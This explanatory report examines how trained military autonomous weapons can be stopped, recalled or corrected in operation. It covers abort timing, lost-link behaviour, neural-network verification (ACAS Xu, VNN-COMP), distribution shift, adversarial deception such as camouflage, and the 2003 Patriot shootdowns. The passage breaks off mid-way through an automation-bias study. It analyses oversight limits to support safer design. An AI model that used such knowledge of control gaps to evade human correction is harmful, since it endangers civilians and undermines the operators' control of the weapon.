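# Correcting trained military autonomous systems while they are operating

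## What it means to correct a weapon in operation

Correcting a weapon in operation means stopping, recalling, redirecting or repairing it after a military force has put it to use. This is simple for a drone flown by remote control, because the pilot can steer it elsewhere. An autonomous weapon has no pilot, so its makers have to give people another way to correct it, such as an abort command, a limit on where it may attack, or a means of loading new software. Armed forces have had autonomous weapons for decades, but some of these weapons, and some military vehicles, now run partly on software that engineers trained on data instead of writing rule by rule. The question of whether training makes a weapon harder to correct is unclear, partly because people use "autonomous" for several kinds of weapon and "correct" for several kinds of act.

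### Autonomous, supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

The usual definitions come from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying the particular object or group to attack. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous system whose operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon has failed. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The wording quoted here dates from 2023, and a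 White House memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun used on US Navy ships since 1980, is an example of human supervision in practice. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, describes how the gun is used. A person normally controls it. When more missiles or aircraft come in than a person can track, the operator switches on an automatic mode, and the gun engages them faster than any human could.

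These categories sort weapons by who picks the target, not by whether anyone can stop them. A homing missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous, provided its crew fires it so that the seeker will probably find only the targets they chose. It may be impossible to control after launch. Horowitz imagines a future air-to-air missile that searches for its target with a trained vision system, and grants that nobody could overrule it after launch. Horowitz considers this acceptable because a commander authorised the attack and an operator fired the missile. Those decisions may well settle who is responsible, but nobody could correct the missile while it is operating.

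A weapon's category can also change while its hardware stays the same. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with a supervising operator, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on every target. That procedure makes the Altius semi-autonomous, though it could be autonomous under a different one.

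### How the software reaches a decision

A programmed rule is a written instruction that people can read, such as "Engage only if the object is approaching faster than 200 metres a second and its path crosses the ship." The computer checks each condition against the sensor readings, and the result is yes or no. If the ship's gun fires at the wrong thing, an engineer can find the line of code responsible. The rule itself may have been bad, because a friendly aircraft can also fly fast towards a ship. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe older autonomous weapons as typically rule-based and non-adaptive, and give the example of the Harpy, an Israeli drone from the late 1980s that homes in on radar transmitters.

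A trained component instead learns its behaviour from examples. To build a neural network that recognises vehicles, people collect images and label them "tank", "truck" or "person". The network is a long calculation that turns the pixel values of an image into one score per label, using a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. At first the scores are useless. A training program compares them with the labels, shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times across the whole collection. Nobody writes down what a tank looks like. In symbols, the network computes *s* = *f*(*x*, *θ*), where *x* is the image, *θ* the parameters and *s* the scores, and training searches for the *θ* that minimises the average error on the collected images. The collections are huge. Forces News, a British military outlet, put Ukraine's stock of drone footage in 2024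 at 228 years of video.

In the field, the score then usually feeds a programmed rule, such as "if the score for *armoured vehicle* exceeds 0.80, lock on". A weapon with a trained component therefore still contains many ordinary written instructions. This matters for correction because people can change a threshold in a minute but cannot usefully rewrite a parameter by hand. The score reflects patterns the network learned from its training images, so 0.87 does not necessarily mean that a tank is present 87 times in 100. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, the founder of the German firm Lancelot Systems demonstrates software that prints a percentage above each Russian vehicle in a picture. Some vehicles near the camera reach 90%, and those in the background get lower scores.

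Developers told Euromaidan Press that they can train such a model in a laboratory or data centre, compress it, and load it onto a small processor aboard the drone, often a Raspberry Pi, which is a cheap single-board computer. If *θ* stays fixed from then on, the model is frozen, and the same input gives the same score over time and on every drone with that version. A frozen model can still store short-term information, such as a target's last position, without changing its parameters. A component that learns in use keeps adjusting *θ* in response to the data it receives. The version in the air is then no longer the one that testers examined, and two drones that were identical when they left the factory may come to behave differently.

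Public talk about military AI blurs this distinction. Lancelot's founder says that the company's model is "learning with every mission flown", but also speaks of the "next iteration", which suggests that the firm gathers footage and trains a new version on the ground. None of the developers whom Euromaidan Press interviewed describes a drone that alters its own parameters in flight. A model's results can also get worse without any change to the model. After Ukraine's drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, the Russians repainted their aircraft and put tyres on them so that they would no longer match the images loaded into a drone.

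Because the model is frozen, it does not change when an operator calls off a mistaken attack. If the camera captures the same view again, the model will produce the same score.

### Where trained components are in use in late 2026

Ukraine offers the best public evidence, and the most common case there is terminal guidance, the steering of a drone over the last stretch to its target. The pilot clicks on an object in the video, and the drone keeps flying towards it even if jamming cuts the radio link. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* calls this "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones, the small explosive quadcopters that pilots fly through a camera view. According to Trench Art, terminal guidance arrived on a large scale on those quadcopters in 2025 and on longer-range winged drones in 2026. Litnarovych reports that the software takes over for the final several hundred metres. Simpler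 versions, which are not trained in any meaningful sense, follow a patch of pixels, while newer ones use neural networks that can still recognise a vehicle as it passes through shadow or under trees. The founder of the Fourth Law, which sells guidance modules, says that a brigade using them raised its hit rate from 20% to 80%, though this figure is preliminary.

Target recognition and navigation without GPS are also routine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. For navigation, a network compares the ground below with stored images of the terrain and works out the drone's position from the match. Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote the paper, told the Kyiv Independent that recognition software can tell a tank from a vehicle from a human, "but not more than that", and that telling a soldier from a civilian remains an unsolved problem. A Ukrainian officer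 also complained to Euromaidan Press that drones regularly failed to detect targets that human pilots spotted. As of September 2026, the Ukrainian agency УНН still reported that AI could not fully replace the operator.

Software that assigns tasks to many drones is used daily in a limited form. Ukraine's Delta system merges reports from drones, satellites and other sensors into one shared map, keeps drones out of each other's way and runs AI analysis on live video. Much of this is ordinary programming. CSIS expects such software to eventually take over choosing targets and weapons.

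Weapons that carry out an entire attack, from search to strike, without a person choosing the target are rare, and the evidence on them is poor. The leading candidate is the V2U, an attack drone that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, can find, select and hit targets alone. CSIS has said both that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Outside observers can probably say only that such weapons have been reported in small numbers.

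The publicly known examples of flight control learned by trial and reward are still experimental. The training data come from practice in a simulator, where a program flies an aircraft and earns points for good results, such as staying behind an opponent. Over an enormous number of simulated flights, training adjusts the program's parameters towards whatever earned more points. In 2023 the US Air Force flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, under machine-learned control in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots aboard the X-62A.

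### Four things "correct" can mean

An invented example helps distinguish these. A loitering drone is a small winged aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. A commander sends one over a four-by-four-kilometre block of farmland, with permission to attack armoured vehicles there for two hours. A frozen model scores whatever the camera picks up, and a programmed rule starts an attack when the score for "armoured vehicle" passes 0.80. An operator 20 kilometres away watches the video and has an abort button. The drone is an autonomous weapon under the US definition because the commander named only a class of target and the drone selects the vehicle. The abort button makes it an operator-supervised one.

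A farmer drives into the block on a tractor with a long sprayer arm folded forward over the cab. From the drone's angle, the outline resembles a hull with a gun barrel. The model scores it at 0.87, and the drone turns in to attack. If it hits, the result is what the directive calls an unintended engagement, meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. The camera, the model and the threshold rule have all worked as built.

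The operator's side could respond in four ways. The first is to abort this one engagement. That saves the farmer for now, but the drone goes back to circling with the same model and the same permission, and the tractor may well score 0.87 again on the next pass.

Recalling the whole system goes further. The drone flies home or lands, and the commander may ground every other drone of its type, since each carries the same frozen model and would presumably make the same mistake. The mission is lost, along with the chance to find any real armoured vehicles.

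A commander who wants to keep the drone in the air can narrow its permissions instead. The operator could mark the field as off limits, raise the threshold to 0.90, or require a human to approve each attack, which would make the drone a semi-autonomous weapon. These measures change the programmed rules around the network but not the network itself. They are also imprecise, since a threshold of 0.90 would prevent an attack on this tractor but also on every genuine target that scores 0.88.

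Only the fourth kind of correction, changing how the system behaves, addresses the mistake itself. If the system used a programmed rule, an engineer would find the faulty condition and rewrite it. Engineers could not change the trained model in the seconds before an impact, because they would have to collect pictures of tractors with folded sprayers, train a new version, check that it still recognises tanks, and load it onto the drones.

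If the drone has already reported an "armoured vehicle" to a shared map like Delta's, that report also needs correcting. The abort stops the drone but leaves the marker on the map, where another unit may see it and send another weapon.

### The steps of a live correction

Any correction made while the weapon is in the air has to go through the same six steps, and it fails if any step fails. Suppose the drone turns towards the tractor from 1,200 metres away and approaches at 40 metres a second, so it will hit in 30 seconds.

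1. Someone notices. The operator is watching other feeds as well, and recognises the tractor 9 seconds into the attack.
2. Someone decides. Is that really a sprayer, and does the operator have the authority to call this off? By now 14 seconds have gone.
3. Someone sends the command. The operator presses abort at 15 seconds.
4. The command arrives. The radio link delivers it at 16 seconds, with the drone 560 metres out.
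5. The system obeys. The flight software drops the attack routine and pulls the nose up, which takes until 18 seconds.
6. The system reaches a safe state. The drone climbs back to its circle, disarms its warhead and waits for orders.

In this version, people spend most of the time noticing the problem and deciding what to do, and they may reasonably do nothing. During a test in western Ukraine described by the Kyiv Independent, light rain blurred the camera of an image-guided attack drone, which then flew off course for about 20 minutes. Its operators did not intervene, and it returned to the practice target on its own. Waiting for the software to recover was a reasonable risk over an empty training field, but it would be a bad decision with a tractor 30 seconds away.

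The trained component affects some of the six steps more than others. It caused the error, and it makes the error harder to notice because the operator gets a score without a reason for it. Pressing the button and carrying the signal are the same whether the target recognition was trained or programmed. Whether a trained component affects the fifth step, carrying out the abort command, depends on the design. If the command goes straight to a programmed flight controller, the recognition network plays no part. If a trained component also flies the aircraft or interprets the operator's orders, the command has to pass through that component.

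The operator in the example has little time to spare. Suppose terminal guidance takes over for the last 400 metres, which the drone reaches 20 seconds into the attack. If the operator needs five seconds longer, the command would reach the drone at 21 seconds, when it is low, perhaps behind a tree line, and perhaps within range of a jammer. If the signal does not get through, the farmer's life depends on the drone's lost-link behaviour, the response to broken contact that its makers or users chose before takeoff. Some settings would make the drone break off and circle. Others would make it finish the attack, which is what terminal guidance is designed to do.

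## How predictable trained networks are compared with programmed rules

Nobody can correct a drone that finishes its attack after losing contact, so someone has to judge before takeoff how its software will respond to whatever the camera picks up. *The Black Box, Unlocked*, published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in 2020, deals with two notions behind that judgement, predictability (what a system will do) and understandability (why it does it). According to *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI*, it covers the factors behind each notion and how the two relate. People can have one without the other. A sailor may know from long experience how a gun behaves without being able to explain it. An engineer who understands every line of a targeting program may still not foresee what it does when two aircraft cross on the radar.

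### Reading and testing a programmed rule

The rule for the ship's gun sets a threshold of 200 metres a second and checks the object's path. An assessor can conclude from reading it, without firing a shot, that the gun will not engage anything its radar measures at 150 metres a second. This covers every object that slow, including kinds nobody has thought of, provided that the radar measures speed correctly and no other part of the program bypasses the rule. People can check both conditions.

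The assessor can also trace a decision. If the computer logs each condition, the record might show that the gun fired because the speed reading was 214 and the path check returned yes. Anyone can then change a reading on paper and work out what the gun would have done.

Longer programs are harder to read, so testers measure branch coverage, the share of the program's yes/no forks that their tests have taken in both directions. Full coverage can still leave many combinations untested. Thirty independent forks give 2³⁰ paths, more than a billion, but a handful of tests can cover all thirty forks. Automatic verifiers fill part of this gap by reasoning about all possible inputs at once. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the fifteenth competition among such tools for ordinary programs. By contrast, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition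 (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) calls the verification of neural networks an open problem.

### Testing and explaining a network

Branch coverage is close to useless for a neural network, because a single picture runs nearly all of its code. Assessors rely mainly on test accuracy, the share of labelled pictures not used in training that the network gets right. Suppose it makes no mistakes on 10,000 of them. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.03%. The assessor can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is lower than that, provided the mix of pictures in the field is the same as in the test.

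Accuracy is an average, so it does not show which kinds of picture a network gets wrong. If a network scores 97% on 10,000 test pictures, an assessor can look through the 300 mistakes and may find an obvious pattern, such as vehicles under snow. But the test cannot show that the network misidentifies a tractor with a folded sprayer unless the pictures include one.

Explanation tools are designed to show what a score depends on. One common kind covers a small patch of the picture, runs the network again, records how far the score drops, and repeats this across the whole image to produce a heat map of the patches that mattered most. For the tractor, the map would probably highlight the sprayer arm, which would help whoever has to repair the model. The map is much less useful for predicting how the network will score new images, because an assessor who has seen the turret highlighted in a hundred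 pictures of tanks still doesn't know what else would produce a high score.

In probing, researchers instead take the intermediate values that the network computes on the way to its score and train a second, smaller model to detect some fact from them, such as whether there is snow on the ground. If this works, the information is present at that point in the calculation, but the score may not depend on it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to alter the intermediate values and see whether the score changes.

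All of these methods examine inputs that have already been collected. Only formal verification covers inputs nobody has tried, by proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated range.

### One task done both ways

The best-studied case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses measurements of another aircraft's position, heading and speed to issue one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its logic for horizontal turns began as a large table of scores. An optimisation program, rather than a person, calculated the scores from a model of how two aircraft move, so the table is not quite a programmed rule. As with a programmed rule, though, anyone can look up what the table prescribes in any listed situation.

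Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that engineers wanted to replace the full table because it took up hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it out by a factor of 180 left 120 million situations and just over 2 gigabytes, which was still too much for certified aircraft computers, where about 120 megabytes would have been acceptable. So they trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the scores, which together need less than 3 megabytes.

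Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, then tried to prove properties of these networks. Each network has 300 nodes, and each node adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If you fix which of the two happens at every node, the network reduces to linear equations, which a standard method can solve. But there are 2³⁰⁰ ways of fixing them, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Their program, also called Reluplex, leaves the nodes undecided and splits one into its two cases only when it cannot otherwise make progress. Splitting about a tenth of the nodes often settled the rest.

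For each property, the program searched for an input that would violate it. If no such input exists, the property holds throughout the range, including between the table's grid points.

| Property, in plain words | Networks checked | Result | Hours for finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the good side of a threshold | 45 | Held for 41, 4 ran out of time | 110 |
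| 2. Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Held for 1, violated by 35 | 23 |
| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Held for all | 11 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Held | 5 |
| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in one region each | 1 each | Held | 83 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time | – |
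| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | Violated | 11 |

The completed runs took about ten days of computing in total. The violation of property 8 was a real discrepancy between a network and the table. Signs of it had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. After looking at the 35 violations of property 2, however, the engineers decided that the property was too strict and the behaviour was acceptable, since the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. The experts had not specified exactly what they wanted, even for a system with a handful of inputs and simple geometry.

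Proving ten properties leaves much of the networks' behaviour unexamined. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the networks with the certified tables, one table for each possible previous advisory. The networks agreed with the tables 92–99% of the time when the table gave "clear of conflict", but only 57–70% of the time when it called for a turn. An overall average would hide this difference. If nine situations in ten were clear, the network with the lowest agreement on turns would still match the table about 94% of the time.

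These figures probably overstate the networks' faults. Boniol and colleagues used tables with ten steps for the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude, but the 45 networks cover nine, so the developers presumably trained the networks on an older version of the tables. Julian and colleagues measured 90–94% agreement on turns between an earlier, single large network and its own training table. Still, the faults lie along the narrow boundaries between one turn and another, where they would do the most harm.

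Boniol and colleagues also found a way to shrink the tables without training anything. They stored each one as a binary decision diagram, a compact chart of yes/no questions that merges repeated parts. A 944-megabyte table shrank to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes, with the same advisory in every listed situation. They had to drop the scores, so this version cannot handle several intruders at once. The resulting program has about 1.5 million lines, too many for anyone to read through. It is predictable almost entirely because a computer can check it exhaustively against any property that someone can state in terms of its inputs.

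### What verification can handle in 2026

Verification tools have improved greatly since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest among thirteen tools, in which the organisers allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu checks. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. A verifier that two people built in two months with an AI coding assistant came second. The largest network had 138 million parameters, so size alone no longer prevents a network from being verified.

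Most of the properties checked for images concern whether a single picture keeps its label when every pixel can change very slightly. One set of problems involves a moving camera, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. A drone approaching at 40 metres a second covers that distance in a quarter of a microsecond, and it moves more than a metre between two frames of ordinary video. Another set uses a YOLO-family object detector on pictures 52 pixels wide, with a much smaller network swapped in to make verification feasible.

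The verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner.

Success with ACAS Xu is therefore weak evidence about target recognition. An ACAS Xu network receives five numbers, each with a physical meaning, whereas a camera supplies hundreds of thousands that have no meaning individually. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) warns that criticism of one kind of military AI may not apply to another, and the same is surely true of reassurance.

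### Why "never fires on a civilian" is not a condition on pixels

A verifier needs a property stated as a set of inputs and a limit on the output. Boniol and colleagues give an example from ACAS Xu. If the other aircraft is between 8,500 and 62,000 feet away, almost directly behind, on nearly the same heading and no faster, the advisory must be "clear of conflict". Every term is a measured quantity, and the property held in all five tables.

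For the drone over the farmland, the property would be that the score for "armoured vehicle" stays at or below 0.80 for every picture *x* in the set *C*, where *C* contains all pictures in which the object ahead is civilian. A colour picture of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 921,600 numbers. To define *C*, someone would have to write inequalities over those numbers that are true for every picture of a tractor, bus or ambulance, from every angle and in every light, and false for every picture of a tank. Those inequalities would themselves be a perfect handwritten recogniser, so the network would not be needed.

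Whether a person is a civilian depends on which groups they belong to and what they are doing, much of which is invisible. A farmer and a fighter in work clothes can produce identical images, so no condition on pixels can put one inside *C* and the other outside it.

Engineers can partly avoid having to define a property in terms of pixels. One set of competition problems, for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, joins the controller to a second network that generates the camera picture from the aircraft's position and heading. The property can then be stated in terms of position. However, the proof holds only for pictures that the generator can produce. A generator of pictures of civilians would have to cover every way that civilians can look, and nobody could verify that coverage either.

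The rule on the ship's gun cannot identify civilians either, but it does guarantee that the gun will not fire at pedestrians or tractors if the radar works, because they don't travel at 200 metres a second. For the drone's network, the provable guarantee is more like "this photograph of a tractor will still score below 0.80 if each pixel changes by no more than two steps in 255". That may be true and worth knowing, but it does not cover other tractors the drone encounters.

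### Unfamiliar scenes and deliberate deception

Distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in the training data and those in the field, can lower accuracy even if the training data included some scenes like those in the field. Suppose 95% of the test pictures show woodland, where the network is right 97% of the time, and 5% show desert, where it is right 70% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 95.7%, but if the drones operate only in the desert, accuracy drops to 70%.

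Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how testing can make this worse. Engineers might train a weapon on many landscapes but validate it only in temperate Europe. If they keep adjusting it until it passes the European trials, it may get worse in the tropics, and no trial would reveal this. Geopolitical Hub's *Black Box paradox* notes that systems often behave predictably in simulated operations but produce unexpected results in the field. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) warns that the quality, availability and biases of data may lead to harmful outcomes that nobody predicted. These are warnings and scenarios rather than measurements.

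Networks trained to recognise road signs can lose accuracy in another country, even though governments design signs to be easy to recognise. Ladner and colleagues report results for compact networks, meant for computers with little power, trained on German signs. The most accurate one labelled 96.45% of German test signs correctly. It managed 88.17% on Belgian signs, counting only the types that the two countries share, and 81.50% on Chinese signs. Its error rate in China was about five times its rate in Germany. A second network was slightly less accurate in Germany, at 95.28%, but more accurate in China, at 83.90%. Choosing between the two on the German results would therefore have meant picking the less accurate one for China.

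We can't tell from this how much a tank recogniser's accuracy would fall when it moves from summer to snow, or from one army's vehicles to another's. Tanks vary more than signs do, and their crews try to hide them.

Adversarial inputs are inputs that someone has altered on purpose, often very slightly, so that a network gets them wrong. A network is usually called robust at a correctly labelled input *x*, within a distance δ, if changing any or all of the values in *x* by up to δ each never changes the label. Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network for this at five arbitrary points. At the first, they found a change of 0.05 that altered the advisory and proved that no change up to 0.025 could. At the fifth, they proved that no change up to 0.1 could alter it, although the proof took four hours. Robustness can therefore vary a lot within one small network, and a good result at one point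 does not show that the network is robust at another.

For photographs, the competition includes networks that researchers had trained to resist such changes, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures of everyday things. One network labelled 83.54% of the test pictures correctly, but a verifier could prove for only 66.04% that the right label would survive every change of up to 2 steps in 255 per pixel value. The verifier ran out of time on another 6.58%, and for the remaining 11% or so it presumably found a change that makes the network mislabel the picture. At least with these methods, training for more resistance greatly reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures. When the same design was trained to resist changes of 8 steps, its ordinary accuracy fell to 57.19% and the proved share to 35.49%.

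An enemy in the field has to work with paint, netting or, as on the Russian airfields, old tyres, because it cannot edit the pixels inside a drone's processor. These measures are cruder, but they don't have to stay within two steps of the original. An enemy can also deceive systems that follow programmed rules. If it learns that the ship's gun ignores anything slower than 200 metres a second, it can send something slower. But the defenders can find the same loophole by reading the rule.

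### Rules surprise their makers too

Programmed systems are less predictable than the comparison so far suggests. Patriot air-defence batteries ran on programmed rules, yet in 1991 accumulated rounding error in one battery's clock let an incoming missile through, and in 2003 Patriots shot down friendly aircraft. Software can also be too large for anyone to understand as a whole, even when every instruction is readable. According to Wood and colleagues, even early military decision-support systems, in use since the 1970s, relied on "intricate decision trees" that developers kept enlarging.

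Experts also had wrong expectations of the certified ACAS Xu tables, even though they could look up every entry. Boniol and colleagues checked the tables against the ten properties that Katz and colleagues had written for the networks, and the tables violated four of them. Property 5 calls for a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Katz and colleagues had proved it for one network, but it failed in two of the five tables. Property 7, which bans strong turns when the aircraft are far apart vertically, also failed in two. Some of these properties may be bad descriptions of what a safe aircraft should do, as property 2 was. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the tables or the properties should count as the truth about the system.

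Trained networks can also make fewer mistakes overall. Julian and colleagues ran the table and the networks through 10 million simulated encounters. The final networks had 1.451 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, against 1.472 for the table. This difference may be due to chance, but the networks were no worse on this measure. They reversed the direction of a turn more often, in 3.14% of encounters against 2.70%. A weapon with a lower error rate kills fewer people by mistake, and it would be unreasonable to prefer one with a higher error rate because its failures are easier to explain.

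A system's error rate is not enough to predict which errors it will make. For example, a rule-based gun might wrongly engage 4 objects in every 1,000, always friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, while a trained gun wrongly engages 2 in 1,000, with no known pattern. If no one intervenes, the trained gun is safer. But a commander who knows the rule-based gun's weakness can reroute friendly aircraft, or switch the gun to manual control when a transponder fails, and perhaps prevent nearly all 4 errors. The commander can't do this for the trained gun without knowing when it is likely to fail. Its error rate in the field is also uncertain, because the figure of 2 in 1,000 comes from tests and the enemy will try to make field conditions different.

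The relative importance of a weapon's error rate and the foreseeability of its errors depends on whether anyone can intervene. For a missile that nobody can recall, the error rate under realistic conditions is the main concern. Foreseeability matters much more when a weapon's safety case relies on human correction, because it determines what the operator can watch for.

Predictability also affects what engineers can do after a system behaves unexpectedly. Once Boniol and colleagues found one violation in a table, they could list every other situation that broke the same property. When the table's developers noticed that it often interrupted a turn with a premature all-clear, they changed the values. Julian and colleagues found their networks harder to adjust. Designers tune ACAS Xu by adding programmed penalties to the scores, for instance to stop a strong turn from ending too early. The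 penalties shifted the table's advice as intended but had less effect on the networks, because training had widened the gap between the best score and the next. The researchers had to retrain the networks with the penalties taken into account.

The operator of the drone over the farmland could face the same difficulty. The operator might raise the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 as a precaution, but nobody can tell by inspecting the network which tractors this would spare. Finding out requires testing the network on pictures of tractors, and the operator may not learn that such pictures are needed until a tractor drives into view.

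## Noticing an error and getting a command to the weapon in time

When a tractor drives into view and the drone turns to attack it, the operator has only as long as the drone needs to get there. The operator's thinking and the radio link use up the same few seconds, so they belong in one sum. If the software locks on to a target at distance *d* and the drone flies at speed *v*, a correction works only if

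*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + *t*₄ < *d* / *v*,

where *t*₁ is the time for noticing the error, *t*₂ for deciding, *t*₃ for sending and delivering the command, and *t*₄ for breaking off the attack. In the tractor example these were 9, 5, 2 and 2 seconds, or 18 in all. The last four seconds hardly depend on the operator, so the distance at which the drone locks on determines how long a person has to think.

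| Distance at lock | Time to impact at 40 m/s | Left for noticing and deciding |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 m | 30 s | 26 s |
| 800 m | 20 s | 16 s |
| 300 m | 7.5 s | 3.5 s |

This operator needs 14 seconds to notice and decide. If the drone locks on at 800 metres, the operator has just enough time, and the drone pulls up 80 metres short of the tractor. If it locks on at 300 metres, it hits before the operator has recognised the tractor. Designers can give the operator more time by making the drone fly more slowly or circle once before it attacks. But a real armoured vehicle could use the same time to drive under trees or shoot back, so armed forces won't always want this.

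### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

More time does not guarantee a correction. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot air-defence crew had about a minute to decide and shot down a British Tornado. Eleven days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. The two incidents killed three airmen and did not involve trained software.

The Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), describes what the first crew saw. They were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The track was heading straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, an electronic signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but got no answer. The track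 met every programmed criterion for an anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, so they did. The track was the Tornado, which had just begun its descent towards its base in Kuwait.

The crew had little reason to doubt the symbol. The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice in spotting false alarms. This battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. They had not loaded one set of the IFF codes that coalition aircraft used, and the Tornado's own transponder had probably lost power without warning the pilots. The programmed criteria were also very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not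 just those Iraq might have had. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, reports that American investigators likewise found that the crew had followed the rules.

According to the Ministry of Defence, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had held their fire, because its flight path was changing. But if the symbol had been right, waiting could have killed the crew. A drone operator runs no such risk by calling off an attack on a tractor, so that operator may be less reluctant to step in than the Patriot case suggests.

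Commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by adding a human check, which contributed to the second shootdown, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. Units left the system in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it, but kept the launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion wanted to prepare for an engagement and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired by itself. There was no ballistic missile to hit, but the interceptor's own seeker found the F/A-18.

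The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different version, based on a summary from US Central Command, which ran the war. In this version, two batteries and the command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile, the matching reports made everyone more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The two accounts disagree on whether anyone meant to fire, but a safeguard failed in both. In Hawley's version a single order cancelled the standby check, and in Central Command's the second battery repeated the first one's mistake.

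Patriot operators can also abort a missile in flight. An Army board later decided that the officer had enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thinks the board's judgment was unfair and a product of hindsight, since the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot faced only nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Patriot engaged all nine, and at least eight of those engagements succeeded. The two mistaken shootdowns amounted to about one for every 20,000 friendly flights, but they made up 18% of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a tiny error rate per aircraft can make a large share of the engagements wrong. The board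 called for more operator control over what a battery does.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study of how well the Army had fitted the system to its users, reports that a series of operational tests had already shown the software misclassifying tracks. Operator training consisted largely of set drills and never covered this finding. The Army's own inquiry called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with so little training. Engineers could read Patriot's rules, but that did not help operators who had not been told about the faults.

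The general who asked for Hawley's study wanted to know how a crew could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can do this reliably. People who only monitor a system lose track of what it is doing, so they notice trouble later and need time to understand the situation before they can act. The Army changed its training after 2003, and crews now learn to question the system's classifications, but as of 2017 similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

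### How readily people follow a machine's advice

Hawley's conclusions rest mainly on one weapon system. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a more controlled experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a second opinion from a supposed team member, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the second opinion was correct.

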